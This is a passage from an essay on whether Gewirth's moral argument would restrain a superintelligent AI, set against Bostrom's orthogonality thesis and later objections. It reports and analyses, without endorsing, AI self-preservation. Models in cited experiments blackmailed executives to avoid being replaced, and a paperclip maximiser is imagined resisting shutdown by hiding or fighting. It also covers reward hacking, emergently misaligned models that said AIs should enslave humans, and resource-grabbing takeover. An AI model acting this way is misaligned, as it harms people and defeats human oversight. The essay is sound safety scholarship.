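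Even a machine that accepts all nine axioms might not behave well. The theorem is that agents have rights, not that anyone will respect them. It also implies that someone could violate those rights, because in Carmo and Jones's logic an obligation exists only if someone could break it.

In 2023, Kornai and colleagues welcomed the proof as the formalisation he had called for, but added that much remained to be done. They suggested that a machine able to carry out the proof "might exhibit safe behavior out of logical necessity". But that ability can't be enough, because Isabelle already has it and has no purposes or duties. The machine would also have to accept the axioms as true of itself and act on the conclusion.

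### Later uses of the proof

The proof has changed little. As of January 2026, the archive listed only one revision to Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's entry, the stronger theorem of April 2019.

Meanwhile, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) had also used it in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* as one of two case studies for LogiKEy, a framework for building programs that reason about ethics and law. The other was European data protection law. A LogiKEy designer works on three layers at once: a logic, an ethical or legal theory written in that logic, and the cases it applies to. If the theory gives absurd answers in a case, the designer can change the theory or even the underlying logic.

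Benzmüller and colleagues wanted to place such a reasoner between an AI system's planner and the outside world, where it would check each proposed action against the theory before the system could carry it out. If a paperclip factory's planner proposed diverting electricity from a hospital, a reasoner equipped with the PGC could block the plan and explain that it interferes with the patients' well-being. But someone would first have to specify that the patients are PPAs and that cutting off the power would harm them. The reasoner might also fail to reach a verdict, because no procedure can settle every question in higher-order logic. Benzmüller and colleagues reported that this is often not a problem in experiments, but a safeguard must always reach a verdict in time.

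This design doesn't depend on Gewirth being right. The planner doesn't have to understand or agree with the PGC, and the designers could replace the PGC with another principle. That makes the approach more practical than Kornai's, but it gives up what he most wanted, a machine held back by its own reasoning. A separate checker is an external constraint, and Kornai and colleagues expected machines to get better at avoiding those.

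Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also planned to build their version of Gewirth's theory into virtual agents as a further step towards assessing Kornai's claim. Such experiments could show whether agents that start with the axioms leave each other alone. But to test Kornai's claim, researchers would have to start with agents that lack the axioms and see whether the agents come to accept them by reasoning.

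## Where the two positions part

### Whether intelligence includes Gewirth's kind of reasoning

Kornai accepted much of the orthogonality thesis. He wrote that it is "largely borne out by self-inspection", because humans are the best example of general intelligence so far and are free to choose their final goals. He doubted only that intelligence and goals are entirely unrelated, since people's choice of career predicts their intelligence fairly well and crime is associated with lower IQ. Bostrom's thesis is compatible with both correlations because it concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), cited Kornai's paper as one reason the thesis needed defending, and pointed out that scientists' morals vary enormously. Darwin was humane, Newton was vindictive, and the microbiologist Shirō Ishii experimented on prisoners.

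Kornai disagrees with Bostrom only about machines that reason well enough to comprehend Gewirth's argument. If the argument is free of errors, he wrote, it will "trump" the orthogonality thesis for those machines. Bostrom's description still holds for machines that reason no better than Attila. A superintelligence could presumably follow any argument that a philosopher can, but Bostrom thought that it could still have almost any goal.

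The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the Principle of Generic Consistency restricts what agents do to each other but allows most final goals. A machine could still want to make paperclips, as long as it used only metal that nobody needs. It would have to give up a final goal only if the goal itself was to harm people. Kornai mainly has to deny that a machine with a harmless goal would take whatever it could use.

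Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, gave this position some indirect support. They thought the orthogonality thesis was true only of intelligence in Bostrom's narrow, instrumental sense, whereas a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control. In humans, general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. A Go program that considers only the board is not a threat. To become one, it would have to realise that it can't win if people turn it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon asked why a machine capable of these thoughts could never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. If they are right, any machine with enough general intelligence to be a threat could probably follow Gewirth's argument.

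In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied that the machine could have the thought and reject it. Anyone can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and intelligence makes people less likely to believe it. Likewise, a paperclip maximiser can consider protecting ecosystems instead, but it needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. It will therefore nearly always keep its goal. Häggström allowed for odd exceptions. If a stronger machine threatens to smash the maximiser unless it switches to protecting ecosystems, and offers it $10^{17}$ paperclips if it does, the maximiser will switch because that gets it more paperclips.

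Häggström admitted that his reasoning would fail if there were objective moral truths, intelligent agents could learn them, and learning them compelled agents to obey them. He called this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and was sceptical of it. He also noted that even if it held, it might not save anyone, because the true morality might favour converting people into whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure.

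Gewirth's argument starts from whatever the agent already wants and doesn't require moral facts that exist independently of agents. A paperclip maximiser could dismiss the Ten Commandments because it cares only about paperclips, but it couldn't dismiss Gewirth's conclusion that way, because the conclusion is supposed to follow from caring about paperclips. That conclusion, the Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC), also protects people's lives, so it rules out using people as raw material. But it would keep people safe only if the machine acted on what it had learned.

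Current methods of training AI give some support to Häggström's side. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), pointed to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its developers specify. Developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, however pointless. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle indefinitely because doing so earns points. Dung left open whether a system trained on an arbitrary reward could learn to handle a wide range of real-world tasks, and whether his point extends to systems trained in other ways.

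### Whether needing freedom gives a right to it

A machine that can follow Gewirth's argument may still find a mistake in it. Kornai thought machines would at least accept the early steps, because he counted freedom and well-being among Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's instrumental goals. He wrote that both men had argued from "considerations of fitness", and that Gewirth had made a stronger case by showing that no agent can act without freedom and well-being.

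Kornai was wrong to read Bostrom and Omohundro as arguing from fitness. Bostrom argued that certain instrumental goals raise an agent's chances of getting what it wants, and he applied this to a machine with no rivals. Omohundro did discuss competition, but his chess robot resists shutdown because it can't win games while it is off, not because robots that resist outlast the others. Kornai was right that Gewirth claims more than they do. Bostrom wrote only of a wide range of goals and situations, and Omohundro of tendencies that designers can counteract. Gewirth's argument requires freedom and well-being to be necessary for every agent, whatever it wants.

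Gewirth's argument could fail to apply to a paperclip maximiser at several steps. The first step requires a voluntary purpose. Kornai set a low bar for this, as he thought any machine capable of nondeterministic computation, in which more than one next step is possible, has the essential features of agency. But he also held that something without a voluntarily selected goal is an instrument, even if it behaves exactly like an agent. The maximiser's programmers selected its goal. If that makes it an instrument, the PGC doesn't bind it, and Kornai's guarantee doesn't cover the best-known example of a dangerous AI.

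Even if the maximiser counts as an agent and accepts that it needs freedom and well-being to make paperclips, it may hesitate to call them necessary goods. Häggström's maximiser gives up its goal for a large enough heap of paperclips, and another might let people melt it down for paperclips if it contained the last available metal. Such a machine nearly always finds freedom and well-being useful, but it would give them up for enough paperclips. Gewirth could answer that giving them up is also an action, which takes some freedom to perform. That seems right, but it shows only that the machine needs freedom until it has given them up.

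The maximiser's best chance to stop following the argument is at the next step, the move from goods to rights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides this move into smaller steps. The agent accepts that its freedom and well-being are necessary goods, concludes that it must have them, and then concludes that other people should not interfere, which amounts to claiming a right. But "must" can express only what an agent needs to reach its goal. A chess player who thinks "I must take that bishop" means that she will lose otherwise, not that her opponent ought to let her take it. The maximiser can say "I must have freedom" in the same sense. It will expect people to try to switch it off, and it may hide, bargain or fight without thinking that anyone owes it anything.

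Even if the maximiser did claim a right, it might not extend that right to people. Its goal doesn't depend on who makes the paperclips, so it could base its claim on how many it will make and grant the same right to any other machine that would make as many. This position is consistent, but it wouldn't protect anyone with other goals. Gewirth would reply, as he did about the burglar, that the real basis of the claim is having purposes at all, but this reply works only if the machine had to claim a right in the first place.

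Philosophers including Alasdair MacIntyre have attacked the same move. MacIntyre, who didn't believe human rights exist, argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something is different from having a right to it. He thought that claiming a right makes sense only in a society with rules about rights, and compared claiming one elsewhere to presenting a cheque where nobody uses money. Gewirth answered that people can claim rights their society doesn't yet recognise, and can demand that it recognise them.

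Bernard Williams's objection, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), is harder to answer. He accepted that an agent who needs freedom has reason to resist interference. But he argued that the agent has to choose between permitting interference and forbidding it only if it is already laying down rules for everyone, and acting for a purpose doesn't force it to do that. Gewirth thought the agent can't avoid the choice, because denying that others ought to leave it alone means accepting that they may interfere. Beyleveld, who defended Gewirth's argument in a 1991 book, stressed that Gewirth speaks from the agent's own viewpoint throughout, so the "ought" at this stage expresses only the agent's interests. That is a good answer to the suspicion that Gewirth assumes morality in order to prove it, but it doesn't answer Williams, because the maximiser can protect its interests without using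 any "ought".

Kai Nielsen wrote in 1984 that Gewirth's central thesis "just has to be wrong" and that the task was to find out where. Kornai welcomed the search for flaws and hoped a formal proof would settle the matter. But Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's proof relies on a premise they added, that a necessary good ought to be realised, and Williams's agent need not accept it. Unless someone derives that premise from agency alone, Kornai's first condition, that Gewirth's argument is conclusive, remains unmet.

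### Whether accepting the conclusion changes conduct

A machine might accept every step of the argument and still harm people. Kornai quoted the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who wrote in 1981 that a person willing to "bear the label irrational" can "skip away happily" with his old beliefs. Kornai thought the consequences were more serious than this suggests. Kant, Kierkegaard and Sartre all treated personal integrity as what holds morality together, and the last two thought that someone unwilling to be himself falls into despair. But there is no reason to expect a paperclip maximiser to feel despair. Kornai himself noted that engineers can already build systems that don't crash when their data are inconsistent.

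Dung made the same objection in a different way. He granted that a superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any human, but argued that if it wanted only paperclips, it would have no motive to act on them. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being moved to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 41 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted this view or leaned towards it. Dung argued that it offers no protection. If a professor explained perfectly why killing is wrong but felt no reluctance to kill, these philosophers would conclude only that the professor wasn't making a genuine moral judgement. They would have to say the same about a machine that condemned killing but killed everyone to make paperclips.

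Kornai's claim faces a similar problem. He defined convincing an agent as getting it to adopt a position as a guide to its future actions, not just to admit that the position is right. If comprehending Gewirth means being convinced in this sense, no machine that comprehends him will harm people, but nobody can tell in advance which machines comprehend him. If it means only following the proof, a machine could comprehend Gewirth without changing how it acts.

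In 2023, Kornai and colleagues conceded that human anatomy supports Hume's view that reason serves the passions, since nobody can commit suicide by holding their breath. But they pointed out that people volunteer for dangerous missions on principle, despite their instinct to avoid danger.

Experiments show that moral knowledge does not always guide a language model's conduct. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic put models in charge of email at fictional companies. The models learned that they were about to be replaced and found a way to prevent it, such as blackmailing an executive who was having an affair. Models from every major developer sometimes used blackmail, and some did so after writing in their reasoning that it was unethical, which is a more serious form of Kornai's cheesecake problem.

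Anthropic has since trained the behaviour out of its own models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, reported that Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed people in up to 96 percent of trials, whereas Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards never did. In one successful set of training examples, the user rather than the AI faced a dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model learned to give thoughtful advice based on Anthropic's written principles. Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching the principles behind good behaviour could work better than giving examples of it alone, and that doing both worked best.

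In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen 3.6-27B produce its own moral training. They gave it a document describing how it should behave and why. The model wrote 7,137 pairs of dilemmas, with the two versions in each pair differing in one decisive fact, such as whether someone had authorised an action. It then graded its own answers, and the researchers trained it on the best ones. On Lynch's tests, the average rate of blackmail, leaking secrets and lethal action fell from 79.1 to 3.8 percent.

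Zhang and colleagues also ran the tests with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.0% | 79.1% |
| After training | 38.4% | 3.8% |

Reasoning made little difference until the model had learned principles to reason from, and then it made a large one. The training also worked less well when the document gave only the titles of its principles, without explanations. These results support Kornai's hope that a machine's reasoning can improve its conduct, but not his hope that reasoning can supply the principles, since people wrote the document. Zhang and colleagues warned that their method could also reinforce flawed values. There is also no sign of the "safety dividend" that Kornai and colleagues promised, as the safest version of the model scored two or three points lower than the original on two tests of knowledge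 and reasoning.

Training can also make conduct worse. Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious or dangerous answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples explained that they needed the flawed code for a security class. The training on undisclosed flaws changed the model's behavior without refuting any moral argument.

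None of these experiments tests Kornai's claim directly. Nobody showed the models Gewirth's argument or checked that they could follow it, and it is unclear whether they have purposes of their own. A model that blackmails someone may fail one of Kornai's conditions. A model that behaves well may have learned only what its trainers rewarded, or may have detected that it was being tested. A direct test would need a conclusive version of the argument, which nobody yet has, and a machine that follows it, has had no training in good conduct, and stands to gain by violating the PGC.

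### Whether competition would favour moral machines

Kornai also relied on moral machines to restrain the rest. The philosopher E. J. Bond had complained that Gewirth turns wickedness into "a kind of intellectual incompetence". Kornai replied that this was the point, because more competent machines could then stop less competent ones from doing wrong. His unproved "son of Lindström" theorem was supposed to guarantee that the most competent machines accept the PGC. He also expected machines to guard their hardware and inputs against tampering but stay open to argument, because a machine that refused to listen to better reasoning would fall behind those that adopted it.

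The drive for resources that Omohundro describes supports the opposite conclusion. A machine that respects people has to leave them their farmland, electricity and metal, while a less scrupulous rival can turn all of it into computers. The moral machine may be better at proving theorems and still lose to a rival with a thousand times as much hardware.

Kornai's example from chess shows how this could happen. Chess programs were already rated several hundred points above the best human players, but he noted that a person who wants to win at any cost can still beat one by feeding it false moves, or by changing a counter in its memory so that it treats some option as already considered. He expected an AGI to be much harder to fool. Even so, the weaker reasoner wins in this example because it controls the hardware and has no scruples about using that control.

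Kornai suggested that something like the PGC might evolve because cooperation is advantageous, but conceded that animals seem to have faced much less evolutionary pressure to cooperate than to develop better senses and muscles. Kornai and colleagues later discussed a thought experiment about two desert islands with one couple on each. On one island, the man respects the woman's wish not to have sex, and their people die out. On the other, he rapes her, and their people multiply. Although the example is about people, it is a problem for any argument that selection will reward respect for others' freedom.

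Kornai also imagined a powerful AGI that uses a cruder agent, like Attila, to do harm on its behalf and shields that agent from interference. He argued that if this AGI accepts the PGC, it lacks integrity, and if it doesn't, machines that do accept the PGC can surpass it. The first answer depends on the machine caring about integrity, and the second on the unproved theorem.

Competition doesn't help against a single dominant machine, which Bostrom calls a singleton, because no rival can penalize it for contradicting itself by harming people. Kornai nevertheless wrote that his bound applies to singletons "even if they are not subject to ordinary evolutionary pressures".

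A singleton would still have reason to gather resources. Bostrom argued that it could colonise much of the observable universe with one successful self-copying probe. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use resources from everywhere else to build defences and computers for working out better plans. Having no rivals would therefore remove Kornai's means of enforcement but not the danger Bostrom described, and how the machine treated people would depend entirely on whether it minded contradicting itself.
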